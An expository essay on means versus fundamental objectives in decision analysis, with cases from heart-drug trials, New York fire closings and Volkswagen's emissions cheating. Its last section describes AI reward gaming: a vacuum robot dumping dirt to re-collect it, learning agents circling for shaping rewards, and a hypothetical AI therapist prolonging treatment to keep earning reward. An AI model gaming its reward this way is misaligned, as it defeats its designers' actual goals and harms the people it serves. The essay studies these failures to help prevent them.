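Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest that people start by giving every objective in a group the same weight and then adjust too little. They use this explanation to estimate and correct the bias. Suppose a resident thinks that illness and cost deserve half the weight each and emissions none, because she wants lower emissions only for the sake of health. If she sees all three objectives, starts with a third for each and moves only halfway toward her real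 view, emissions end up with a sixth of the weight.

Many of these findings rest on averages, and Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn against using averages from large groups to draw conclusions about individuals. If three people each put all their weight on a different objective, the average weight is a third for every objective, although nobody weighted them equally. When splitting an objective reliably raises its average weight, it must have changed somebody's answers, but the increase could come from a few people who changed their weights a lot or from many who changed them slightly.

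Marttunen, Belton and Lienert also studied 61 real decisions about energy and the environment and found a pattern in the opposite direction. In most of these cases, people used hierarchical weighting, first dividing the weight among the main objectives and then dividing each share among its parts. The researchers compared the largest and smallest branches of lopsided hierarchies. In 71 percent of 103 sets of weights, the average objective in the smallest branch had more weight than the average objective in the largest.

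One likely reason is that people do not give a branch enough extra weight for having more parts. If one branch has two parts, another has five, and all seven are equally important, the larger branch should get two and a half times the weight of the other, but people seem reluctant to divide the weight so unevenly. Some of the difference may also reflect what they really cared about, since nobody could check their stated weights against their true ones.

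The kind of damage a means objective does therefore depends on how the weights are set. If the city divides the weight between health and cost before anyone sees what health includes, adding emissions as an objective under health leaves the total weight on health unchanged but reduces the weight on illness. Plan A could therefore still beat plan B.

Removing an objective can cause problems too. In their work on concise hierarchies, Marttunen and colleagues point out that when an analyst merges two objectives, people may give the combined objective less weight than they gave the two separately. A city that merges illness and emissions into one health objective should therefore ask its officials again how much they would pay to prevent illness.

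### Repetition as a reminder

Showing people the same fact in several forms can also help them. In *Translated Attributes as Choice Architecture*, Ungemach, Camilleri and colleagues (2017) call these forms translated attributes. A car's fuel economy, for example, can appear as gallons per 100 miles, annual fuel cost or a greenhouse gas rating, and the official U.S. fuel economy label has seven such figures. Unlike the parts of a split objective, which can vary independently, translations rise and fall together, so someone who can convert between them learns nothing new from a second one.

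In the first experiment, 320 Americans made nine choices between a cheaper car and one that used less fuel. They saw the price of each car and either one or two figures for its fuel economy. Those who saw two figures chose the efficient car more often, whether or not one of them was the greenhouse gas rating. They may have just counted the figures that favored each car, since the efficient car was now better on two and worse on one.

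The greenhouse gas rating also had an effect of its own. People with stronger environmental attitudes were more likely to choose the efficient car if they saw the rating, but attitudes made no clear difference among people who did not see it. Ungemach and colleagues compare the rating to a signpost because it reminds people of something they care about and shows them which option serves it.

To separate this effect from counting, the researchers gave 761 people a single choice and showed everyone the same number of lines. Everyone saw price and annual fuel cost, plus either gallons per 100 miles or the greenhouse gas rating. More people chose the efficient car when they saw the rating, and the difference was largest among those with strong environmental attitudes. The efficient car cost $1,425 more over five years, even after fuel savings.

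A further experiment with 606 people showed that other reminders could also lead people to choose in line with their environmental attitudes. Participants saw the price and either the annual fuel cost or the greenhouse gas rating. Those who saw the fuel cost chose in line with their attitudes if they had first filled in the questionnaire about those attitudes or watched a short lesson on how fuel cost relates to emissions. Without either reminder, only those who saw the rating did.

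Average attitude scores were almost the same whether people filled in the questionnaire before or after choosing (53.64 and 53.60, on a scale from 15 to 75). Answering it first therefore seems to have reminded them of values they already had. This is some evidence that people do not get their objectives from the list they are shown, at least for a concern as familiar as the environment.

The results are compatible with the case against double counting, because using less fuel is a means to two separate fundamental objectives, spending less money and doing less damage to the climate. A buyer who sees only the fuel cost may forget the second objective, and the greenhouse gas rating brings it back into the decision. The buyer can then score total cost and emissions without double counting. Gallons per 100 miles should get no weight of its own, since most buyers have no other reason to want to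 burn less fuel.

The effect of merely adding another line is what one would expect from double counting. Ungemach and colleagues accept that steering people this way could be a trick. They defend the signpost effect because it depends on what each person values, so different translations could lead different people to different cars.

Their experiments show that the rating moved environmentally minded people toward choices that fit their values, but cannot show whether it moved them too far. The researchers find it plausible that some buyers also took the rating as a hint that they should choose the efficient car, though this alone would not explain why the response depended so much on people's attitudes. An analyst can still use translations as reminders while people list their objectives, then remove the duplicates before anyone assigns weights.

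## What happens when a means is optimized in place of its end

Decision makers can also leave out the end and pursue only the means. This avoids double counting but can still lead to a bad choice. In Keeney's story, the division manager who pursued cheaper production instead of profit overlooked other ways to raise profit and lost customers when quality dropped.

In *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers, Keeney points out that a choice can be no better than the best alternative considered. An objective that keeps a good alternative off the list can therefore do as much harm as a bad choice from a full list. His 1992 book of the same title treats means objectives as controllable but not essential. People can list every way of achieving a means and still ignore the other ways their alternatives affect the end.

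### When a means can replace its end

A courier firm that wants to spend as little as possible on a trip can pick the route that burns the least fuel if fuel is the only cost that differs between routes. But suppose one route saves $4 of fuel and has a $6 toll. A driver who minimizes fuel will take that route and cost the firm an extra $2.

The substitution is safe if every alternative affects the end only through the means, and more of the means is always better for the end. Let m(a) be the amount of the means that alternative a achieves, and x(a) the level of the end. Both conditions hold if

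x(a) = f(m(a)) for every alternative a in the decision context

where f rises whenever m rises. The alternative with the most m then also has the most x, which is why profit could stand in for the pipeline owners' income. If alternatives affect the end by other routes as well, the relation becomes

x(a) = f(m(a)) + r(a)

where r(a) is the effect of those other routes. Choosing b over a because b has more of the means is then a mistake whenever

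r(a) − r(b) > f(m(b)) − f(m(a))

Option b loses more in other ways than it gains through the means. The toll road saves $4 on fuel but costs $6 more in other ways.

The other condition can fail even when there is only one route. Lowering the blood sugar of someone with diabetes protects their health up to a point, but very low blood sugar can kill them, so a doctor who kept lowering it would eventually do harm.

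Often the means only changes the odds of achieving the end. In that case, once the decision maker knows m, knowing which alternative produced it must reveal nothing more about x. The right utility for a level of the means is then the expected utility of the end at that level:

v(m) = E[u(x) | m]

This formula matters when plans differ in cost. Knowing that f rises is enough to rank plans that cost the same, but deciding how much to spend also requires knowing how steeply it rises.

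Whether the substitution is safe also depends on which alternatives people have. Fuel use may be a good guide to cost among the routes the courier firm had in mind. It becomes a poor guide if the firm pays a bonus for saving fuel and a driver starts skipping the most distant customers. The firm had not considered that alternative when it checked that fuel use rose and fell with cost.

### Natural, constructed and proxy attributes

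People may pursue a means even when they know it isn't the end, because it is what they can measure. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) distinguishes natural, constructed and proxy attributes. The examples in this table are illustrations for a flood plan.

| Type of attribute | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Measures the objective itself on a scale in general use | Number of people who drown |
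| Constructed | Measures the objective on a scale that somebody writes for the decision, with a description of each level | Disruption to a village, from 0 (nobody has to leave home) to 5 (everyone has to move away for good) |
| Proxy | Measures something related to the objective, often a means to it | Share of homes that receive a warning within an hour |

An attribute's type depends on the objective as well as the scale. Tons of exhaust, for example, are a natural attribute for "minimize emissions" but a proxy attribute for "minimize illness."

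Keeney and Gregory say an attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Exhaust measured in tons meets three of these criteria, since everyone can agree on what a ton is, an agency can collect the figures, and the public can understand them. But it doesn't measure illness directly, and it isn't comprehensive because it leaves out anything a plan does for health without changing emissions. People who use the figures every day will quickly notice an ambiguous definition or missing data, but they may never notice that the figures are indirect.

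Many indices that rate companies' environmental performance for investors add up tons of pollution without regard to where companies release it. An investor who follows such an index may therefore favor a company that pollutes less but does more damage.

Keeney and Gregory treat choosing an attribute as a decision in itself and provide a model for making it. This seems right, because the five properties can conflict. A direct measure of illness may take ten years to collect, and a scale that experts construct in an afternoon may be direct but hard for others to understand.

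### Emissions in place of illness

In *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (1987), Fischer, Damodaran, Laskey and Lincoln tested Keeney and Raiffa's view that preferences over proxy attributes may be too complicated for people to assess reliably. Each participant in the experiment made two sets of judgments about pollution control. In one set, the outcomes were the cost of control and the amount of illness that pollution caused. In the other, they were the cost and the level of emissions, an indirect measure of illness.

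Each participant's first set of judgments implied what the second set should have been. Suppose a participant would pay $100 million to reduce illness from 1,000 cases a year to none, and values each case equally. If the largest possible cut in emissions would reduce the expected number of cases from 700 to 300, preventing those 400 cases is worth $40 million to this participant. An offer of $100 million for the cut would be two and a half times what it is worth to them.

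Nearly all the participants gave emissions more weight than their own views on illness justified. The bias was large, and in a simulated policy decision it led to a substantial loss of expected utility.

The researchers compared three explanations of how people value an emissions level. People might base the value on their best guess about the illness it would cause, on the worst case, or on a general sense of how important each objective is. The results strongly supported the third explanation. A participant who thinks health is about as important as money will give similar weights to illness and cost, and then to emissions and cost, without considering how much illness a given cut in emissions would prevent.

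A participant might also want lower emissions for the sake of forests or clear skies, and giving emissions extra weight would then be reasonable. Such concerns could account for part of the gap, but they do not explain why general importance predicted the answers so well.

The design is otherwise strong because it compares people with themselves, so a difference in values between two groups could not have produced the result. The result also implies that warning people about proxies may not be enough, since participants knew that emissions stood for illness and still gave emissions too much weight.

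As with double counting, an analyst can avoid the problem by using proxies only to forecast the objectives. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* (2006) examines a version of this approach for decision makers who are given a ready-made list of attributes. The decision maker identifies the objectives behind the list, builds a model that predicts each objective from the attributes, and then weights the objectives. In simulations, this produced less error than weighting the attributes directly, except when there were few attributes and few objectives. The exception is plausible because each additional model can introduce error, and there is less to gain from the modeling when the list is short.

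### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives. Nobody knew whether they did, as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) acknowledged.

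According to Veeva's study record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 clinical centers began randomizing patients in June 1987 and planned to enroll 4,400. Patients first took the drugs openly, and only those whose irregular beats responded were then randomly assigned a drug or a placebo. The trial therefore tested the drugs on patients in whom they had already achieved the means objective of suppressing irregular beats.

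In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. According to the final totals in NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of the 743 on placebo had died after an average of ten months. The table divides these deaths by cause.

| Cause of death | On the drugs (755 patients) | On placebo (743 patients) |
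|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Everything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3 percent on the drugs and 3.5 percent on placebo. At the placebo rate, about 26 patients on the drugs would have died, so the drugs probably caused about 37 deaths in this group alone. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) concludes that doctors should not give either drug to heart attack survivors whose irregular beats cause few or no symptoms, even though the drugs may suppress the beats at first.

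Unless suppressing irregular beats is itself dangerous, the drugs must have caused the extra deaths in some other way. They may sometimes have triggered a more dangerous rhythm than the one they suppressed. The irregular beats may also have been mainly a sign of a badly damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would have done little good. The trial could not show how the drugs killed people, or whether suppressing the beats had a small benefit that the harm outweighed.

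The choice of outcome affects how much harm a trial can detect. This trial's main outcome was sudden cardiac death, and its investigators also counted deaths from all causes. If they had counted only deaths from irregular rhythms, they would still have found the drugs harmful, but they would have missed the difference between 17 and 5 deaths from other heart problems, most of which involved a new heart attack followed by shock.

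*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) reports that earlier records on the two drugs, covering more than 3,000 patients, contained no sign of this danger. This is likely because heart attack survivors often die anyway, so a doctor without a comparison group will attribute a death to the disease. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when the investigators stopped that part early as well because of excess deaths.

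Keeney's distinction would not have prevented this by itself. An analyst drawing a means-ends network in 1986 would probably have asked cardiologists and drawn an arrow from suppressing irregular beats to preventing sudden death. But the network would have shown that the drugs were worth taking only if that arrow was correct, and that checking it required counting deaths.

### Response time and fires in New York

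A fire department has similar difficulty deciding where to put its crews. Its purpose is to reduce deaths and damage, but it is hard to say how many people will die because a particular firehouse closes. It is much easier to say how much longer the next fire engine will take to arrive.

Fire alarms in New York City rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the city's firefighting resources stayed about the same. The city hired RAND to help. Kolesar worked on the project, and he and Green later called response time the "key proxy" for the department's performance in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (2004).

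The team's most useful result was a simple formula. In an area of size A with N available fire companies, the average distance from a fire to the nearest company is roughly

distance = c × √(A/N)

where c is a constant. Four times as many companies halve the distance. Closing one company out of ten increases it by about 5 percent, and closing one out of two increases it by about 41 percent. The researchers then sent people out with stopwatches to find how long fire engines took to cover a given distance, over the objections of the firefighters' union.

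The city used this work to decide where to make cuts. In 1972 it closed six companies and moved seven others. By 1978, during a severe budget crisis, it had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies. The models identified the changes that seemed likely to damage fire protection least, and they helped the city defeat lawsuits from the union and affected neighborhoods.

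Thomson (2012), a critic of later closings, quotes a 1975 article in which the RAND researchers presumed that faster responses would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown." They were confident that f rises but did not know how steeply.

RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) measured part of the relation, using data on 115,000 building fires in the city between 1968 and 1970. It counted a fire as serious if more than 15 percent of the building's contents were destroyed. An estimated 3 to 7 percent of fires were already serious when the department sent out a crew. In nine of the ten cases examined, the share that was serious when the crew arrived rose with the distance the crew had to travel. In wooden and other non-fireproof buildings, that share typically rose by about 5 percent per mile.

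This supports the presumption that shorter distances are better, but the effect appears to be small. The 5 percent is probably relative to the share of fires that are serious, since the study's other comparisons only make sense that way. If 50 fires in 1,000 are serious after a one-mile trip, between 52 and 53 would be serious after two miles. In a district with ten companies and an average distance of one mile, closing one company would add about 0.05 miles to the average. By this estimate, about one more fire in every 7,000 would become serious.

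The calculation covers damage on arrival, not deaths, and people who live beside the closed firehouse face a much longer wait than the average. The study also compared fires in different places, so differences between neighborhoods could have affected the result. Still, if distance had an effect of about this size, other consequences of the cuts may have mattered more.

Crew size is the clearest example. In 1975 the city reduced engine crews from five firefighters to four and ladder crews from six to five. A smaller crew can arrive just as quickly, so anyone judging the cut by response time alone would have no reason to object, even if four people take longer than five to get water on a fire.

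Workload also affects response times. Before the closings, some fire companies answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, nearly one an hour. When the city closes a busy company, neighboring companies take its calls and are more often away when the next fire starts. The researchers had studied how often companies were unavailable, but the model that most influenced the closings calculated static response times, which do not show how delays build up on a busy night.

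Thomson also objects to how planners compared neighborhoods. Planners using the RAND approach looked for places where the city could close a company and still leave response times as good as in other areas with similar hazards. Cities tend to add companies where there are many fires, which shortens response times there and makes those areas look overprotected when money runs out. Thomson found that 21 of the 26 companies New York closed in 2003 or planned to close in 2011 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

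Suppose one neighborhood has 400 serious fires a year and an average response time of three minutes, while another has 50 serious fires and an average of five minutes. Closing a fire company in either would add one minute to that neighborhood's average. A planner who wants equal response times will close the company in the first neighborhood, which adds 400 minutes of waiting a year, compared with 50 in the second. The planner's mistake is to treat equal waits as the goal when the number of fires differs so much. A planner who minimized the average response time over all serious fires would keep the company in the first neighborhood.

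Thomson's count is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a dense city many places are next to a high-risk area. The firefighting trade magazine that published it also had readers with an interest in preventing closings. But the objection does not depend on the count.

Deborah and Roderick Wallace went further, arguing that planners should have used actual deaths, injuries and damage instead of calculated travel times, and that the 1970s cuts set off an epidemic of fires that spread from one neighborhood to another. RAND researchers disputed their criticism in print. The effect of the closings is hard to separate from whatever had already doubled the number of alarms before 1972. The Wallaces' point about measurement is easier to accept, since the city cut fire companies for several years before RAND published its estimate of how distance affected fires.

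### Points, numbers and bonuses

In the pollution experiment and the fire department case, people did not know exactly how much of the end a given amount of the means would produce. People can also put too much weight on a means when they know exactly what it will get them.

*Medium Maximization* (Hsee, Yu and colleagues, 2003) studies tokens, such as points, that are worth nothing in themselves but that people receive for their effort and can trade for something they want. The paper calls such a token a medium. In one experiment, some students could choose between a gallon of vanilla ice cream for six minutes of work and a gallon of pistachio for seven. Other students would earn points for the work and trade them for the ice cream.

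Suppose the shorter task earns 60 points, which can be exchanged for vanilla, and the longer one earns 100 points, which can be exchanged for pistachio. Someone who prefers vanilla should still choose the shorter task, since it takes less time and leads to the flavor they like more. But 100 points look better than 60, and the researchers found across their experiments that a medium such as points could change which option people chose.

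They describe three ways this happens. Points can make an option look better even when the reward they buy is no better, as with the ice cream. Points can also make a reward look certain when it is not, for example if a task always pays ten points but the points only buy lottery tickets. Finally, points can hide diminishing returns. A worker who earns ten points an hour may see the fifth hour as just as rewarding as the first, even though a fifth gallon of ice cream is worth much less to them than the first.

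Money is also a medium, though far more useful than points. Spiller and Ariely (2020) note that people respond to the stated amount of a wage or price even when what the money will buy stays the same. A worker may be pleased with a 5 percent raise in a year when prices have also risen by 5 percent.

Part of the explanation may be that points are numbers. *Does counting change what counts* (Chang et al., 2024) suggests that people find numbers easier to compare than other descriptions, and so become more sensitive to differences that appear as numbers. If this is right, a means with a precise figure attached has an advantage over an end described in words, regardless of how important the means is. A city council might react strongly to a 12 percent fall in emissions and hardly at all to a report that children near the bus depot cough less.

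In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) use "surrogation" for managers' tendency to lose sight of a strategy and act as though its measure were the strategy itself. For example, a hotel chain that wants loyal guests may track loyalty with a survey. A manager who surrogates will treat the survey score as the goal, and may value a change that raises the score even if it does nothing for loyalty.

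A manager may also chase the score because it earns a bonus. In that case the company has paid for the wrong thing, and the manager is not confused. Reminding managers of the strategy may help if they have forgotten it, but it will do little if they are responding sensibly to their pay.

Choi and colleagues found less surrogation in their experiments when pay depended on several measures of the same strategy than when it depended on one. Having several imperfect measures probably makes it more obvious that none of them is the strategy. Using several measures to judge managers doesn't conflict with the advice to keep overlapping objectives out of a value model, since a company can still score loyalty only once when it decides whether to renovate its hotels.

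### Why people target means anyway

Despite these failures, pursuing a means is often sensible, because the end may come too slowly or too rarely to guide anyone's work. In the heart trial, 26 of 743 patients on placebo died in ten months, so a doctor with twenty such patients would expect fewer than one death in that time. The doctor could see from a recording whether a drug suppressed the irregular beats, but could not tell from twenty patients whether it saved lives.

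Even a large organization can have trouble measuring progress toward its fundamental objective. Suppose an ambulance service has an average of 100 avoidable deaths a year, and a new dispatch rule would reduce the average to 95. If deaths occur as independent rare events, a year under the new rule will have at least as many deaths as a year under the old one more than a third of the time. The service would need about twenty years under each rule to be reasonably confident of detecting the improvement. If the new rule also shortens the average response time by twelve seconds, the service could detect that within a year from the records of 50,000 calls.

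Focusing on response time helped New York in this way. Green and Kolesar describe a 1969 study by E. S. Savas, who simulated the ambulance service of one hospital district in Brooklyn. Ambulances waited at the hospital, and the city was considering a second garage closer to where most calls came from. The simulation suggested that this would substantially reduce response times. It also led Savas to the broader idea that ambulances did not need to wait at hospitals at all. New York later began stationing them along the streets. The means objective of reducing response time helped people find an alternative they had overlooked, because keeping ambulances at hospitals had been an even narrower means.

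The end may also be outside the control of whoever is given the objective. Emission standards for cars are the usual example. A carmaker can control what comes out of an exhaust pipe, but not where people drive or how many of them have heart disease. A regulator can test a car's exhaust in a laboratory but could hardly trace one person's illness to one model of car, so nobody could enforce a goal that told carmakers to "minimize health effects".

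This division of labor works if the regulator uses the end to set the target and gives the carmaker only the means. The regulator's choice affects health in several ways, so it has to consider health directly when deciding how strict the limit should be. An engineer's choice between two car designs affects health mainly through the exhaust, so the two conditions for a safe substitution may come close to holding for those designs.

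Running an engine on less fuel and more air reduces carbon monoxide but can increase nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. A carmaker with a limit on carbon monoxide alone could meet that limit and make the air worse. Regulators can deal with a known side effect like this one by limiting nitrogen oxides too.

Alternatives that nobody anticipated are harder to deal with. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in diesel cars that recognized an emissions test and reduced nitrogen oxides only while the test was running. Regulators wanted clean air. Low emissions were a reasonable means to that end, and the laboratory test was a reasonable measure of emissions. But the company that had to meet the target had its own objectives, and it found a way to pass the test without making its cars cleaner on the road. Measurements of cars on the road revealed that they emitted more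 than they did in the test.

Targeting a means therefore works best when someone has tested its link to the end for the kind of alternative being considered, and keeps checking that link. Doctors target high blood pressure because large trials have shown that several kinds of drug that lower it also prevent strokes. They had no such evidence for suppressing irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors; they knew only that people with irregular beats died more often. With trial evidence, doctors can target the means in individual patients without waiting to see who dies, though a new drug that works differently may need its own trial.

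New York's planners had good reason to use response time to choose between two sites for the same fire company. The crew, equipment and cost would be much the same at either site, so the main difference would be how quickly the company reached fires. They had much less reason to use it to decide how many companies the city needed, because that decision required knowing how much a minute was worth in lives and property. And response time was almost no help in deciding whether to save money by closing companies or by sending out smaller crews.

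## Proxy objectives in AI systems

Volkswagen's engineers cheated on emissions tests even though they knew that regulators wanted clean air. An AI system can fail in a similar way without any information about what its objective is for, because its designers have to specify the objective and may specify a means objective instead of the fundamental one.

### The vacuum cleaner

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI, describes a robotic vacuum cleaner whose designer judges it by how much dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. The robot can get the highest score by picking up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and picking it up again. In a room with 100 grams of dirt, a robot that cleans once scores 100, while one that repeats the cycle ten times scores 1,000 and leaves the floor dirty for much of the day.

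Picking up dirt is a means to a clean floor, and the amount collected is a good enough measure for a robot that cannot put dirt back. If the robot can dump dirt, it can collect more without making the floor cleaner, so the amount collected is no longer a safe substitute for cleanliness.

Russell and Norvig suggest giving a cleaning robot a point for each clean square at each moment, perhaps with deductions for electricity and noise. They advise designers to measure "what one actually wants in the environment" rather than how they think the machine should behave. This resembles Keeney's advice to score fundamental objectives and leave out means objectives.

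Designers who follow the rule still have to find out what people want. Two robots can keep a floor equally clean on average, one by doing a mediocre job all day and the other by cleaning intensively and then stopping for long periods. A household that has guests every evening would prefer the second robot if it finished before they arrived. A robot scored on the number of clean squares could also do well by blocking the door so that nobody walks on the floor, but the household wants to use the room.

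### Rewarding progress

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behavior to get more. Its designers often have a practical reason to break Russell and Norvig's rule. Suppose a system is learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gets a reward only when it arrives. At first it falls over within seconds, so it may never reach the goal by chance and never learn what earns a reward. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for signs of progress, a practice known as reward shaping. Doctors and fire departments also target means because the end comes too rarely to guide them.

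In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a system for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, according to course slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The system learned to ride in circles. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a similar case from 2016. Designers rewarded a boat in a racing game for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle through the same targets without finishing the lap.

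Circling can earn the bicycle more points than riding to the goal. Suppose, for illustration, that the bicycle starts 100 steps from the goal and earns 1 point for every step that brings it closer, plus 50 points for arriving. It loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 150 points and ends the ride. On a circular path, about half the steps bring the bicycle closer, so it earns about 500 points in 1,000 steps and can keep going.

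Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without changing which behavior is best. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says how promising the situation is. When the system moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts when it comes one step later. If γ = 1, later rewards count in full, and F is the change in potential. For the bicycle, the designer could set the potential to minus the distance from the goal. The table shows a loop that starts 50 steps away, goes two steps closer and comes back.

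| Move (distance from goal) | Reward for progress only | F with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 49 | 1 | (−49) − (−50) = 1 |
| 49 to 48 | 1 | (−48) − (−49) = 1 |
| 48 to 49 | 0 | (−49) − (−48) = −1 |
| 49 to 50 | 0 | (−50) − (−49) = −1 |
| Whole loop | 2 | 0 |

The loop earns nothing under F because F adds a situation's potential when the system enters it and subtracts the same amount when the system leaves. The potentials cancel this way along any path, so the total depends only on where the path starts and ends. Every ride from the starting point to the goal, direct or not, earns 0 − (−100) = 100 extra points, so the extra reward cannot favor one route over another.

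If the bicycle stops 30 steps short, it has collected 70 points for getting that far. To keep an early stop from changing the total, the designer can assign a potential of zero to the end of every ride, successful or not. The last move then adds 30 points, so every ride from the same start again earns 100, and only the bonus for arriving distinguishes a successful ride.

When γ is below 1, a reward that comes n steps later counts γⁿ times as much, and the sum over a path is

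(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel again. As n grows, the first term on the right shrinks toward zero, provided the potentials are bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the system does from s₀.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if a designer knows nothing about how the environment works, rescaling the rewards and adding rewards of this form are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best behavior. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing all the changes to a reward function that preserve the best behavior.

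Designers can express means objectives as potentials. These objectives then guide the search but stay out of the final comparison, as they do for analysts who follow Keeney.

The guarantee covers only the optimal behavior, which a system may never find. Adding a potential also leaves any mistake in the original reward in place. If a vacuum cleaner is rewarded for picking up dirt, adding a potential will not stop it from dumping the dirt to pick it up again.

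*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid robot that learns to run, notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics rely on more direct shaping, which lacks this guarantee. In its tests, rewards based on potentials hardly sped up learning, but they were more robust. Some designers may also want the changes in behavior that direct shaping causes, such as a smoother gait. A smooth gait is then one of their ends, and they should include it in the reward as a separate objective.

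### When people's choices set the reward

Instead of writing a reward function, designers can have a system estimate one from people's choices. Developers do this when they train language models on which of two answers people prefer. This method can turn means objectives into fundamental objectives without anyone deciding that it should.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant observes her. Her choice could mean that she likes vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or that she dislikes them but eats them for her health, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream.

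A common method for learning a reward function from human comparisons assumes that people compare two short sequences of events only by how good the events themselves are. But people also think about what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues study a simple case in which people compare single steps from the same situation and take everything they expect afterward into account. They prove that, with unlimited data, the method produces a reward function that measures how promising each situation is, when it should measure how good the situation is in itself.

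A 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge shows a similar effect. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The reward function the system learned gave it credit for reaching the top of the ladder, and the system stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

Even a small reward for a means can cause this. Marklund and colleagues demonstrate it in an imaginary environment with three situations. In the ordinary situation nothing happens, but at each step the system has a small chance of moving to a preparatory stage, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can either stay or go on to the goal, which is worth many points and leads back to the ordinary situation.

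Suppose the chance of moving on is 1 in 100 and the goal is worth 100 points. A designer mistakenly gives the preparatory stage a reward of 5 points when its true value is −1.

| Behavior | True average per step | Average with the mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always go on to the goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the preparatory stage | −1 | 5 |

A system that maximizes the mistaken reward will stay in the preparatory stage forever, which is the worst thing it could do. Any reward above about 1 point would have had the same effect, even though that is only 1 percent of the goal's value. Such a small reward is enough because the system can collect it at every step but can reach the goal only about once in a hundred steps. The city with two plans for cleaner air chose only once, so it could make a much larger mistake before it picked the worse plan.

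The theorem applies only to this environment, but Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem elsewhere if the goal is hard to reach repeatedly and a means to it is easy to repeat. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, and then for longer. If the system learned from therapists' choices that resisting for a minute earns a reward, it could keep asking for one minute, because a cured patient would leave and the rewards would stop. They acknowledge that a well-meaning company would notice and correct this, but the system might then pursue another means.

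### Reward functions for automated driving

Designers make these mistakes in practice too. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to control a car. They were confident that 13 of the papers used reward shaping, and they thought two more arguably did. Some reward functions favored staying near the center of the lane, and others favored passing other vehicles, steering straight or avoiding lane changes. These are often good habits, but a driver should change lanes to keep away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

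The researchers studied ten of the papers in detail, usually by writing to their authors. Eight of the ten included shaping, but none of those eight separated it from the designers' real objective or discussed whether it could change which behavior was best.

Knox and colleagues compared the scores of a car that stays safely parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to calculate both scores, and seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. For example, if a car earns 1 point for every 100 meters of a ten-kilometer trip and loses 20 points for a crash, driving halfway and crashing scores 50 − 20 = 30, while staying parked scores 0.

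To find how much risk a reward function tolerates, the researchers looked for the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked score equally:

score(parked) = p × score(arrive) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

Suppose a function assigns 100 points to arriving, −100 to crashing halfway and 0 to staying parked. Driving then has a higher expected score than staying parked whenever a safe arrival is more likely than a crash, so p, the break-even probability of arriving safely, is one half. On trips of ten kilometers, a crash would have to score about −10 million for driving to have the higher expected score only when the car averages more than a million kilometers per crash.

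By this measure, none of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate for such teenagers.

All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward function by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily, so the designers do not seem to have based their weights on questions about tradeoffs.

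The designers may have kept the penalty for crashes low because a driving system that still crashes often could respond to a heavy penalty by learning not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the penalty at its proper level in the true objective, then starting training with a lower penalty and raising it as the driving improves.

These were research projects, one of them set in a racing game, so the results are weak evidence about cars that companies put on the road. Deciding what counts as shaping also takes judgment, though comparing a crash with a parked car only requires adding up the points. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that researchers on automated driving still paid too little attention to designing reward functions.

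### Ends that the reward leaves out

A reward function can consist entirely of fundamental objectives and still omit some. Omissions are likely because people asked to list their objectives usually think of only about half of them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much harm an omission can do.

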